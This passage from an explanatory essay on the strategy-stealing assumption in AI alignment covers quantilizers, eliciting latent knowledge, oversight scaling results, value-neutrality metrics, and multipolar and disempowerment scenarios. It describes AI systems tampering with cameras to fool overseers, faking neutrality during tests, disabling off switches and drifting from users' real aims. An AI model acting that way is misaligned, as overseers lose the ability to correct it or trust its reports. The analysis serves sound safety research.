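The same limit makes the quantilizer uncompetitive. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the right purchase of metal, and the quantilizer ranks this purchase first. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer makes the purchase with probability $10^{-9}/10^{-2}$, or one in ten million, while the rival makes it for certain. To raise the quantilizer's chance to one half, developers would have to set $q$ at $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and the guarantee would then allow 500 million times the expected harm of a person's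 actions. The guarantee also weakens when a plan has many steps. If the quantilizer makes ten choices in a row with $q = 0.1$, the bound on the whole sequence allows $10^{10}$ times the expected harm.

These numbers favour the quantilizer because they assume it ranks the purchase first, which requires a measure of success that accounts for the metal's value. One repair is to use a better base distribution, such as the proposals of an amplified overseer, so that good purchases are less rare and take less search to find. But if those proposals are already safe and competitive, the quantilizer adds little.

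### Aiming directly at human values

An AI with a fixed estimate of human values can buy the metal. It has its own long-term goal, so it can act on its forecast without anyone's approval, as its rival does.

It instead fails the standard because its users can't redirect it. Their score is therefore close to zero however much metal it owns, even if the estimate happens to be right. Christiano is also quite sceptical that developers could find an accessible quantity that captures everything people care about and simply have an AI optimise it.

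Christiano and colleagues suggest replacing the estimate with a procedure. A person today can't evaluate the distant future, but she can say which of several possible versions of herself tomorrow she would trust to decide. She might prefer one who has eaten to one who missed a meal. The AI predicts her choice, then predicts whom that version would choose, and continues until it reaches a version who understands enough to evaluate its plans.

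The AI would only need to understand that future people will be unhappy if they end up powerless, without predicting that person's opinions in detail. It should therefore keep them safe and gather influence that they can use later, which would make it compatible with strategy-stealing again. But the procedure depends on honest answers about what has happened to each possible person. If the AI reported only what looked good, people might hand their decisions to someone who only appeared healthy on camera.

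### How the proposals compare

The table gives each proposal's result in the metal case. The verdicts follow from the reasoning above and not from experiments.

| Proposal | Would its users get the metal? | Verdict | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a person | No, because a person wouldn't buy it | Fails | Imitate an amplified overseer |
| Narrow value learning | No, unless the user is already trying to buy it | Fails as a whole system | Use it as a step in amplification |
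| Approval by an unaided overseer | Only if she happens to approve | Fails | Informed oversight |
| Iterated amplification | Only if the overseer can work out the forecast at a reasonable cost | Passes where tasks break into parts | Elicit what the model knows |
| Debate | Only if the judge can follow the case for it | Passes where the truth is easier to defend | Cross-examination, and eliciting what the model knows |
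| Systems that only answer questions | Yes, if people can extract the forecast | May pass for slow decisions, fails for fast ones | Better tools for reading networks |
| Impact penalty | A small stock at most | Fails if the penalty is strong | Exempt influence that the user controls |
| Quantilizer | Almost never at safe settings | Fails | A better base distribution |
| Fixed estimate of human values | The AI would buy it, but users couldn't direct it | Fails | Let people choose whom to delegate to |

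### Eliciting latent knowledge

Several of these repairs would work much better if people could get a model to report what it knows. In an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The AI considers sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow, predicts what a camera will show after each, and carries out one that leads to a good-looking video. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI has to take the tampering into account, so it has the information its owners need.

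Developers could add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions. They would train it on simple cases in which people know what happened. But two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor knows into terms that people understand. If a thief has swapped the diamond, it reports the swap.
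- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe. If the fake is convincing, it answers that the diamond is safe.

They differ only when people would be fooled, and people can't supply correct labels for those cases.

A solution to ELK must also be competitive, meaning that the modified system uses about as much computation as the unaligned one, in training and in operation, and performs about as well at its original task. The system also must not give an answer when its latent knowledge unambiguously includes a better one.

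Christiano and colleagues search for a solution through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, where it would fail. For instance, the builder might have a person operate the vault and secretly plan a trick, so that the labels come from someone who knows more than the viewers. The breaker replies that a reporter could simulate an ideal viewer who checks for every trick a human could invent. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands.

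The builder might then favour whichever reporter needs the least computation, hoping that honesty is quicker. The breaker imagines a thief who first tampers with the camera so that nobody can detect a theft. At that point the reporter can already determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he will take it, so it can save time by answering "safe" immediately. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video.

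The narrow version of ELK covers only questions that people already understand, such as whether they are alive and whether the camera shows what is really there. A solution would let users ask such questions about the future that each plan leads to. If buying the metal led to futures in which they were safe and still controlled their property, and ignoring it did not, their AI could buy it without their ever understanding why. The AI would still have to predict ten years ahead, but so would the rival's AI.

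Even a complete solution to narrow ELK would miss some manipulation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a marketer who wants more paperclips and picks a ten-second advertisement so cleverly that a viewer decides five years later to devote her time to making them. None of the events she could ask about looks wrong. The paper suggests that such cases might be handled by comparing her with the versions of herself who saw other advertisements and don't care for paperclips, but it describes this idea as far from settled.

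In December 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible at perhaps 50%. The counterexamples show only that no known proposal is guaranteed to work. A proposal that fails in the worst case could still work in practice, because a reporter trained on easy questions might answer hard ones honestly.

### Hubinger's two tests of competitiveness

Hubinger evaluates his 11 proposals on competitiveness as well as alignment. He rejects doing nothing, even though it is safe, because it doesn't help with the danger from other AI. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished AI could do the work that people want advanced AI for.

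Both of Hubinger's tests are more lenient than the strategy-stealing standard, so a proposal can pass them and still leave its users behind an unaligned rival. The standard has to hold for any group of users, including those with no lead over their rivals. An AI could also do every job people gave it without finding the metal, because nobody asked it to look.

Hubinger gives few firm verdicts, since most of his answers depend on unknowns such as how well people will be able to read networks. But in his comparison, the same feature often makes a system both more competitive and less safe. One example is recursive reward modeling, a form of amplification in which the AI learns to pursue a reward based on feedback from a person with AI help. The AI can consider ideas that no human would produce and learn long-term strategies that short-term approval wouldn't reward, so it is more likely to buy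 the metal. Hubinger warns that both abilities could also be dangerous, and that models trained this way might compete with each other for control of the system. This supports Wei Dai's suspicion that deference and long-term success conflict, though it doesn't prove that no design can combine them.

### Measurements of oversight

Experiments can partly answer how well a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between the two and rates the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A model's rating at a particular oversight game rises with its general ability, except among models too weak to play properly and models so strong that extra ability no longer helps.

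The study fits this relationship for four games, then uses it to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

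For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent expects to score about one point in eleven games. The success rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger.

These results are discouraging for any plan that relies on oversight alone. Even at debate's success rate, developers who needed three independent successes in a row would get them only about 14% of the time. But debate succeeded more than five times as often as Wargames, so a better form of oversight might improve on debate.

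The figures are relevant to whether people can trust a stronger AI, but that trust is only half of what the standard requires. An overseer could catch every betrayal and still reject so many good plans that her side fell behind. The games also have answers that the researchers can use to score the players, so Engels can estimate how often oversight fails when somebody knows the truth. In the metal case, nobody will know it for ten years.

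Overseers could get more information by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This would help them decide whether to buy the metal if the model wrote down its forecast and the evidence for it. If the forecast remained an intuition that the model never put into words, overseers could read all of its reasoning and still have no reason to buy.

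## Serving every value equally well

Comparing an alignment scheme with an unaligned rival makes sense only if there will be a rival. Rohin Shah, who had already asked how the world would reach the 99-to-1 case, made this point in the comments on Evan Hubinger's *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019). He argued that if people can build unaligned AI but not aligned AI, they have already failed to make the strategy-stealing assumption true. If they can build aligned AI, they presumably won't deploy the unaligned kind, so he saw little reason to worry about it. He accepted accidents and malice as exceptions but thought that whether people could align AI at all mattered much more.

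Hubinger replied that he had a different scenario in mind. He thinks of strategy-stealing as a property that a single AI has if it is equally good at optimising all the different things people might want. An AI without this property could do harm even in a world with no unaligned AI, because the values it serves well would crowd out the ones it serves badly.

He also thought Shah's division of AI into aligned and unaligned was too coarse. Hubinger expects developers to produce AI that tries to do what its user wants but doesn't necessarily work out for her what that is. The user then has to supply the goals herself, and if the AI is much better at some of them than at others, she may get a future she wouldn't have chosen.

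### A contest among AIs, or copies of one AI

Wei Dai noticed that Hubinger had been switching between two readings of strategy-stealing, and Hubinger agreed. The contest reading, which is Christiano's, concerns whether an AI can match the strategies of the other agents in the world. The single-system reading concerns what would happen if many copies of one AI were put to work for many different values. The AI fails if some values would then gain on others. A system or training procedure that passes is called value-neutral, meaning it serves every goal in a given set about equally well.

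Hubinger had treated the two as one because he expects most early advanced AIs to have similar alignment properties, since copying a working design is easier than inventing a new one. If everyone, including someone who wants paperclips, uses copies of one system, that person can gain an advantage over the others only if the system is better at making paperclips than at serving other people's goals.

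The readings lead to different answers when competitors use different systems. A value-neutral AI can still lose to a stronger rival of another design. An AI can match every rival at making money and be much better at some uses of the money than at others. If one company or government controlled all advanced AI, there would be no rival AI to compare under the contest reading, but the AI could still favour some of its owner's goals over others.

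It isn't clear whether this problem appears among Christiano's eleven failures. A commenter who had discussed it with Hubinger thought the closest match was the failure to align AI, but noted that one could call an AI aligned even if it wasn't value-neutral.

### Sundar Pichai's aligned AI

In 2020, Hubinger gave the example of an AI aligned with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, in the sense that it tries to do whatever he tells it to do. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants other people to be happy, his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. The AI in the example is much better at making money than at improving the world.

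Pichai might then give the AI a lot of power so it can make money for Google, without realising that his other values will lose out in the long run. Or he might realise this and give it the power anyway, because Google has to compete with companies that use similar systems. The AI doesn't disobey him or pursue a goal of its own in either case.

Shah asked why people couldn't tell such an AI not to push too hard on the goals it understands until it has figured out the rest. This seems like a good solution for an owner with no competitors. Pichai could tell the AI to hold back on profit and spend a decade learning what makes people's lives go well. But if other companies don't give their AIs the same instruction, Google falls behind and loses influence to people who didn't wait. Shah's remedy therefore requires either a monopoly or an agreement among competitors to hold back too.

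### What failure looks like when goals are easy to measure

Hubinger compares the outcome to one that Christiano described in *What failure looks like* (2019). In Christiano's example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, or build a model of Bob and use it to search for something that will persuade him. But nobody can learn by trial and error whether Alice's election would lead to the kind of society Bob wants, so anyone helping him find out whether he *should* vote for her has to understand politics well enough to explain why a vote would have good results.

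Christiano also says that it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. The easier goals already have an advantage in today's institutions, and he expects machine learning to widen it by trying far more strategies than people can.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people at first notice when a measure has stopped tracking what they care about, and they fix it. Eventually the system becomes too complicated to repair by reasoning, so they have to make repairs by trial and error too, which again means aiming at something measurable. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, and by the time civilisation spreads to the stars, present human values are one force among many.

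Christiano offered the story to describe what happens if people fail at intent alignment, whereas Hubinger thinks an AI that follows instructions could bring it about. How far they disagree depends on what counts as trying to do what the user wants. If Pichai's AI could see that its work on profit was ruining his other goals and didn't tell him, Christiano would have good reason to call it unaligned. If it couldn't see this because it understood profit much better than welfare, then it was trying to do what he wanted, and Hubinger has identified a problem separate from intent alignment.

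The researcher Carl Shulman doubts that a world could stay in this condition for long. He expects people with fairly aligned AI to immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, then reverse most of the damage. If they have already lost the power to reverse it, he expects them to lose nearly everything. His first prediction assumes that AI would be good at alignment research. That is doubtful if AI is mainly good at work people can check, because it's hard to tell whether an alignment method will work on AI much smarter than its overseers.

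The strategy-stealing assumption suggests another reply. Someone who cares about public welfare can have the AI make money now and spend it on welfare later. If that works, the AI's skill at making money serves every value equally well, and it doesn't matter that the AI is bad at pursuing welfare directly.

The plan can fail when the owner spends the money. Even with a billion dollars, she has to tell programmes that help people from programmes that only appear to, and her AI is bad at that. She may also have less influence than she thinks. Christiano imagines investors who try to change the world with their profits while their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. So the reply works only if someone fixes the AI's weakness before the owner needs to spend her savings.

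### Measuring what each goal gains

Hubinger's 2019 post includes a formula for value-neutrality. Let $Y$ be a set of goals, and let $f$ be a procedure that takes a goal $y$ and returns a policy $f(y)$, which is a rule for how to act in every situation. Let $V_y(\pi)$ be how much value policy $\pi$ can be expected to produce according to goal $y$, with later value counting for somewhat less. Then

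$$\text{neutrality}(f,Y)=\operatorname{stdev}\{V_y(f(y))-V_y(\text{no-op}) \mid y\in Y\},$$

where "no-op" is the policy of doing nothing. For each goal, the formula takes what that goal gains from the procedure over doing nothing. The standard deviation then measures how far the gains differ from one another. A perfectly neutral procedure scores zero, so a high "neutrality" means that the procedure is not neutral. The calculation also needs units of value that are comparable across goals.

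The formula adapts one from attainable utility preservation, an impact penalty that Alex Turner and others had proposed. Turner's penalty for taking action $a$ in situation $x$ is

$$\text{impact}(x,a,Y)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y\in Y}\left|Q_y(x,a)-Q_y(x,\text{no-op}(x))\right|.$$

Here $Q_y(x,a)$ is the value that the best policy for goal $y$ could still obtain after the action, and $C$ is a scaling constant. If $C$ is the number of goals, the penalty is the average size of the change, whether good or bad.

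The table applies both calculations to the same changes in value for two goals.

| Change for each goal | Average absolute change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| +5 and +5 | 5 | 0 |
| +5 and −5 | 5 | 5 |
| +10 and 0 | 5 | 5 |

Turner's measure treats all three cases alike, because its purpose is to discourage large effects of any kind. Under Hubinger's measure, a large effect is acceptable if every goal benefits equally. Hubinger originally kept the absolute value signs, and Turner pointed out that they were a mistake. With them, a procedure that helped one goal by 5 and hurt the other by 5 would have counted as perfectly neutral.

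Hubinger also evaluates a whole procedure instead of one action. He regards this as a difference in purpose more than in concept, but a maze that Turner described suggests that the difference matters. Half of the possible destinations lie behind a one-way door on the left, and the other half lie behind one on the right. Walking through either door helps half of the goals and rules out the rest, so any single action that makes progress favors some goals over others. A procedure that learns the goal before choosing a door can serve every goal equally well.

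Hubinger had a practical use in mind, which bears on the problem of the obscure metal, where an overseer who can't value the metal rejects the purchase and her side falls behind. If developers could split the AI into an objective and a search procedure, they could check that the objective was acceptable, for instance that it was corrigible, and separately check that the search favoured no objective over another. Hubinger suggests that the AI could then pursue any strategy it could show to be value-neutral, without having to justify that strategy to the overseer in the usual way.

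This would be a large gain in competitiveness, but the check on the objective has to cover a case that Turner raised. Avoiding deactivation is useful for almost every goal, so it barely changes the standard deviation. A rule that excused neutral strategies from scrutiny could let through an AI that disabled its own off switch. Turner had asked because Hubinger's post said that actions have objective impact, meaning impact regardless of one's goals, to the extent that they are not value-neutral. Hubinger replied that he had the contest reading in mind there, on which an AI that can't be switched off does change who controls the world's resources.

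### Measuring optimization power in bits

The 2019 formula compares amounts of value, so it depends on how one puts profit and public welfare on a common scale. In 2020 Hubinger proposed a definition that uses ranks instead. It builds on Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, which is how high the outcome a system achieves ranks among possible outcomes for a given goal.

The yardstick is a quantilizer, which here ranks the options in a base distribution $p$ by goal $U$ and picks at random from the top fraction. Let $q^*$ be the smallest fraction for which it does at least as well as model $M$. The model's optimization power for that goal is

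$$\text{opt}_U(M)=-\log_2 q^*,$$

measured in bits. Each bit means cutting the options in half once more.

A training procedure takes a goal and returns a model, written $\text{train}(U)$. Under Hubinger's definition, it is compatible with strategy-stealing if

$$\operatorname{stdev}\{\text{opt}_U(\text{train}(U)) \mid U\in Y\}$$

is small, where $Y$ contains the goals that people might actually want AI to pursue.

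Suppose a procedure produces two models. The first makes plans for profit that are as good as a random pick from the top 1/1024 of options, while the second makes plans for public welfare that are only as good as a random pick from the top 1/8. Since 1024 is $2^{10}$ and 8 is $2^3$, the scores are 10 bits and 3 bits. Their average is 6.5 bits, and each is 3.5 bits from it, so the standard deviation is 3.5 bits. The table compares this procedure with three others.

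| Training procedure | Profit | Public welfare | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at profit only | 10 bits | 3 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Weak at both | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| Strong at both | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| No better than a random choice | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The weak procedure is perfectly neutral, and so is one that produces useless models. A scheme could therefore meet Hubinger's requirement of neutrality without meeting Christiano's requirement of competitiveness. One could cover both by requiring every goal in the set to score about as many bits as the best unaligned AI achieves for its own goal. Only the procedure in the third row would pass against a rival with 10 bits.

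The choice between the first two rows is less obvious. Somebody with no competitors should prefer the first, because the AI is just as good at promoting welfare and much better at making a profit. In a competitive economy, the extra 7 bits could leave her worse off, because they move resources towards whoever cares most about profit. But a developer who weakened the AI's pursuit of profit to make it neutral would incur an alignment tax, giving an advantage to competitors who didn't. The only way to make the AI neutral and keep it competitive is to make it better at the goals it now serves badly.

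### Objections to the definitions

The number of bits depends on the base distribution. Hubinger suggests a universal prior, which gives more weight to policies that a short computer program can specify. A commenter noted that under this prior, a search method can score differently on two goals even if it works equally well for both. A policy that is good for a complicated goal usually has to contain a description of that goal, so such policies are rarer and finding one counts as more optimization. If the two goals take 20 bits and 50 bits to describe, their scores could differ by 30 bits for that reason alone, which gives a standard deviation of 15. The commenter proposed correcting each score for the length of the goal's description, and Hubinger agreed.

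Someone else wondered whether the correction would be too generous. An AI with one goal written into its code isn't compatible with strategy-stealing, even if a programmer could easily change that goal. Another suggestion was to measure how much one has to change a system to give it a new goal, and how well it performs afterwards. That seems useful, because Pichai would be in a very different position if improving the world required retraining his AI from scratch instead of giving it a new instruction.

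The universal prior also has stranger results. If somebody in a very simple universe writes a policy in a prominent place, a short program can specify that policy by simulating the universe and pointing to the place. The policy then counts as simple even if it is trillions of pages long. A more ordinary distribution, such as one over what a competent person might do, avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which person the evaluator chooses. A plan that one in 1,024 executives and one in eight charity workers would think of scores 10 bits if the evaluator starts from executives, but 3 bits if the evaluator starts from charity workers. The whole gap in the worked example could be an artefact of that choice.

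The 2019 formula can wrongly indicate favouritism when some goals are impossible for anyone to advance. For example, an AI might make many more paperclips, but no AI can make more perpetual motion machines. If the gains for these two goals are 10 and 0, the standard deviation is 5, even though the AI has shown no favouritism. The commenter who raised this problem thought rescaling the goals might help but didn't know how to do it.

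Ranking doesn't solve the problem either. No option can produce a perpetual motion machine, so all options tie on that goal. Picking from any top fraction then does as well as any model, and there is no smallest fraction to put into the formula. Hubinger fixes this by requiring that picking from a smaller top fraction always give a strictly better result. This excludes impossible goals, but it also excludes any goal that can be fully achieved. If many different plans would keep Pichai's family perfectly safe, the goal of keeping them safe doesn't qualify, though he plainly wants that.

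The set of goals matters even more than the base distribution. A developer who included only profit, sales and advertising clicks could get a standard deviation near zero without serving anything else. Even an honest list can mislead if most of its goals are easy to measure. With 99 goals at 10 bits and one at 3, the standard deviation is only about 0.7 bits, even though the neglected goal is 7 bits behind the rest. Reporting the lowest score as well would reveal the gap. Hubinger says in the 2019 post that future work should remove the need for a set that contains everything people care about, and the need to evaluate policies in situations that nobody can sample in advance.

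One commenter warned that a deceptive model might make itself look neutral during testing. Hubinger answered that the measure concerns the algorithm the model runs internally, not its output. He conceded that a model could still do this if its objective included the future consequences of passing. Developers would therefore also need a guarantee that the model is myopic, meaning that its objective covers only the current task. The test is then subject to all the difficulties of interpreting a network's internal workings.

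Shah disagreed mainly because he didn't expect anyone to be able to separate optimization cleanly from objectives. He was also unsure whether value-neutral optimization makes sense independently of the environment in which the AI acts. Another reader supported this doubt by arguing that an AI that cares about only a few things has no use for knowledge about anything else, so the supposedly neutral part of it may be incomplete. For example, an AI that makes paperclips might know a lot about steel wire and very little about friendship, and giving it a new objective wouldn't supply the missing knowledge.

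Hubinger accepted that some procedures work better for some values, though he didn't think the problem was that bad. He had in mind a procedure something like predicting which action will produce the most value and taking it. He wanted to avoid a systematic bias, such as a procedure that works only for goals that are very easy to specify. His example was a system that pursues a goal by training another AI on it, where the second AI might pursue a simple proxy instead.

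Shah's objection is a bigger problem for the proposal to skip oversight than for the 2020 definition, because the proposal requires developers to examine the search and the objective separately. The definition only requires comparing finished models, each trained for its own goal. A model trained to help people make friends might have the knowledge that the paperclip maker lacks. But an evaluator would need to train and assess a model for every goal on the list, and the results might not hold in a different environment.

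### Whether present AI does better at work people can check

No one seems to have calculated either measure for a real system. There is some evidence on the related question of whether AI does better when a computer can check the result. METR had reason to expect that it would, because developers now train models partly on tasks that a program can grade.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 submissions and found that a project couldn't use any of them without substantial further work. Each had at least three kinds of fault, such as missing documentation or too few tests of its own. Submissions that had passed the automatic tests still needed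 an estimated 26 minutes of repairs, but there were only four of these, and the original developers didn't make the estimates.

METR published a larger study seven months later, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 submissions by five AI models without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for that inconsistency, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI submissions that had passed the automatic tests. The models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their test score.

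If easily measured goals pulled steadily ahead, that trend would matter more than the size of the current gap. The models' acceptance rate rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference shrinks and loses statistical significance if one counts only models that were the best available at release. METR also doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. They each had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

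Automatic scores can also be too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests attached to open-source changes can be too strict, because they were written to check one specific solution. METR looked for this and found that the tests had rejected valid work in one of 27 issues, which is too little to explain a 24-point gap.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a task that is much harder to check. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the results as if for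 a leading conference, and rejected both of the agents' papers with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' failures resemble Hubinger's example more than a story about treacherous AI. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, though they ignored some explicit instructions about length and timing. AI reviewers also gave them largely the same criticisms that the human experts made later. But the agents responded to fundamental problems by adding caveats, and both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. They seem to have been trying to do good research without being able to judge what good research was.

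Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways in a run on one of the questions, so the result probably isn't peculiar to one system. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers might train agents on the reviewers' verdicts and narrow the gap. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers can do this, because they had only bad papers to show them.

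Neither METR nor Kirgis and colleagues designed their studies to test value-neutrality, and their results can't substitute for such a test. The same user wants a program's code to be both working and readable, so comparing those two qualities doesn't compare the goals of different people. Publishing at a leading conference is also hard for humans. An agent whose paper was better than 999 out of 1,000 attempts would have about 10 bits of optimization power and could still be rejected. To compare goals fairly, researchers would have to know how ordinary attempts at each goal turn out, and neither study measured that.

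A direct test could have one base model produce 1,024 plans for each of several goals. Judges would rank the plans for each goal, and researchers would see where plans from a model trained for that goal fell in the ranking. Ranking would be easy if the goal were profit in a simulated market. For public welfare, the judges would need to recognise which plans really help people. If they could do that reliably, developers could train the AI on their judgements and remove much of the bias they were testing for.

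## Many aligned AIs and a bad collective outcome

Suppose developers overcome all these difficulties, so that every person, company and government has an AI that tries to do what its user wants, serves any goal well and is as capable as its unaligned rivals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks good values could still lose. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, he describes two ways this could happen and complains that people often confuse them.

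Aligned AIs can still produce a bad collective outcome in two ways. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than they would be under an agreement they could have reached. In an arms race, for example, both countries would rather keep small arsenals and spend the money on something else. The second is a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, where competition favours some values over others even if nobody wastes resources.

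Both sides of an arms race would welcome an agreement they could trust, so better ways of making agreements should help, except against an agent that wants weapons for their own sake. Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination can prevent much of the waste, but he thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways.

He also points out that some goals are a handicap in themselves, unlike alignment taxes in the usual sense, which come from the difficulty of pointing an AI at the right goal. A user who won't let her AI lie or steal gives up some profitable plans, and no advance in alignment research will change that.

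### Companies that stop answering to anyone

Most alignment research concerns one person and one AI. Andrew Critch and David Krueger call this case "single/single delegation" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions. They question whether studying it is enough, and also consider cases with many people, many AI systems, or both.

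Critch described a concrete version of the worry in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his main story, companies adopt software that advises managers. Soon it does the managers' jobs, and companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies, which Critch calls a production web, trade with one another, use robots to build whatever they need, and improve their own software. People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so it's hard to prove harm in court, and regulators can't follow the transactions. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve people, nobody can shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

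Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In the bank version, some countries regulate strictly, but production moves elsewhere until they give in or decline. The story ends the same way each time, which he compares to a group walking to a restaurant. It doesn't matter who is in front, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others, so persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member. Similarly, he thinks that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems won't be enough, and that people will also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

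Christiano, in an exchange with Critch, objected that the story depends on the AI being badly aligned. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate and grow as fast as it could, but the shareholders could spend the proceeds as they liked. If oxygen were running out, the company's AI would work as hard to secure it as other AIs worked to secure electricity. Christiano asked which decision by an aligned automated chief executive would leave the company's owners with nothing.

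Critch answered that the board makes the decision. At first the automated chief executive regularly checks with the board that it is doing what they want. The checks slow the company down, so the board drops them, even though the AI warns that it will then follow their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop dropping their checks. Critch thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, and warns against treating a number close to 1 as 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That arithmetic applies only if errors multiply and nobody corrects them. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its user content from day to day while drifting away from what she really wants is a central example of misalignment.

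Christiano is right about this case under the strategy-stealing standard, which counts only influence that users can still direct. Critch's board can have a fast AI or one it controls, but not both, so its AI fails the standard. Critch's story is a good account of how competition could push people into adopting such AI, but it doesn't show that everyone could have AI that meets the standard and still lose.

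### How quickly ruthlessness wins

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much people lose by caring about anything besides growth. Critch expects entities that want resources only to acquire more resources to outcompete those that care about, say, people's relationships with their children. Christiano thinks the growth-focused entities would win very slowly. In his example, the average person saves 99% of her income and someone else saves 95%. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the 95% saver's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold, so her share has fallen by about a third. (Christiano's rough figure was a half.) He adds that taxes typically transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers.

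Critch suggested a faster route, in which two rival cultures both want to preserve human values, but a faction in one of them cares more about efficiency. The faction makes its culture stronger, so the rival allows a similar faction to grow. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders. Because the two factions share a simple aim, Critch expects them to cooperate with each other better than their host cultures do.

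Christiano doubted that companies would work together to maximise the world's output, because competition rewards those that look after their own profits. Chinese and American widget makers might produce more widgets if they shared their discoveries freely, but an American company that gave its discoveries away would lose to one that sold them. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. They might, but companies that cared about human welfare could make the same deal, so it gives ruthless companies no special advantage.

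Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures will give up control step by step this century until humans die out. Carl Shulman thought that reasonably good one-to-one alignment would remove most of the risk. A few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and their AIs would warn them that they were about to die along with everyone else. These governments are also few enough to bargain with each other, and have avoided nuclear war so far. Shulman acknowledged that leaders might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that AI might let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

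His argument is persuasive about a catastrophe that would kill the people in charge, but less reassuring about a gradual loss that would leave them rich.

### Losing influence along with work

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe such a loss in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This can happen without any AI trying to seize power. Carlsmith thinks the clearest way to put the intuition behind such papers is that some competitive disadvantages remain after developers eliminate the usual alignment tax.

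Carlsmith separates work from the values that direct it. When a security guard protects a family's children, for example, the parents' values direct his work. Carlsmith is confident that human labour will become uncompetitive in the long run, but thinks human values might still compete if AIs do the work. This suggests a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, which is that people can lose their jobs and keep their influence as long as they own things and have AIs that serve them.

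The reply works better for humanity as a whole than for most individuals. The strategy-stealing standard compares users with an unaligned AI that has equal resources, and many people's main resource is their ability to work. Suppose one family earns $50,000 a year in wages and another receives the same amount from investments. If AI drives wages to zero, the first family has nothing for even an excellent AI to invest. Humans could still own 99% of everything, and the 99-to-1 argument would still hold, but most people would have no share to protect. Governments could give them a share through taxes, but Kulveit and colleagues ask whether governments would keep sharing wealth with people they no longer need. The strategy-stealing assumption doesn't help answer that question.

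### Wars that nobody wanted

The standard also measures shares, so it doesn't count losses that fall on everyone. If two countries with equally good AIs fight a war that destroys half of what they own, each may still have half of what remains, and both AIs would then meet the standard.

In 2022, Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni asked when aligned AIs would fight in ways their overseers didn't endorse. For this to happen, the AIs must either lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what their overseers would want in a conflict. Consulting the overseers must also fail to prevent the fighting.

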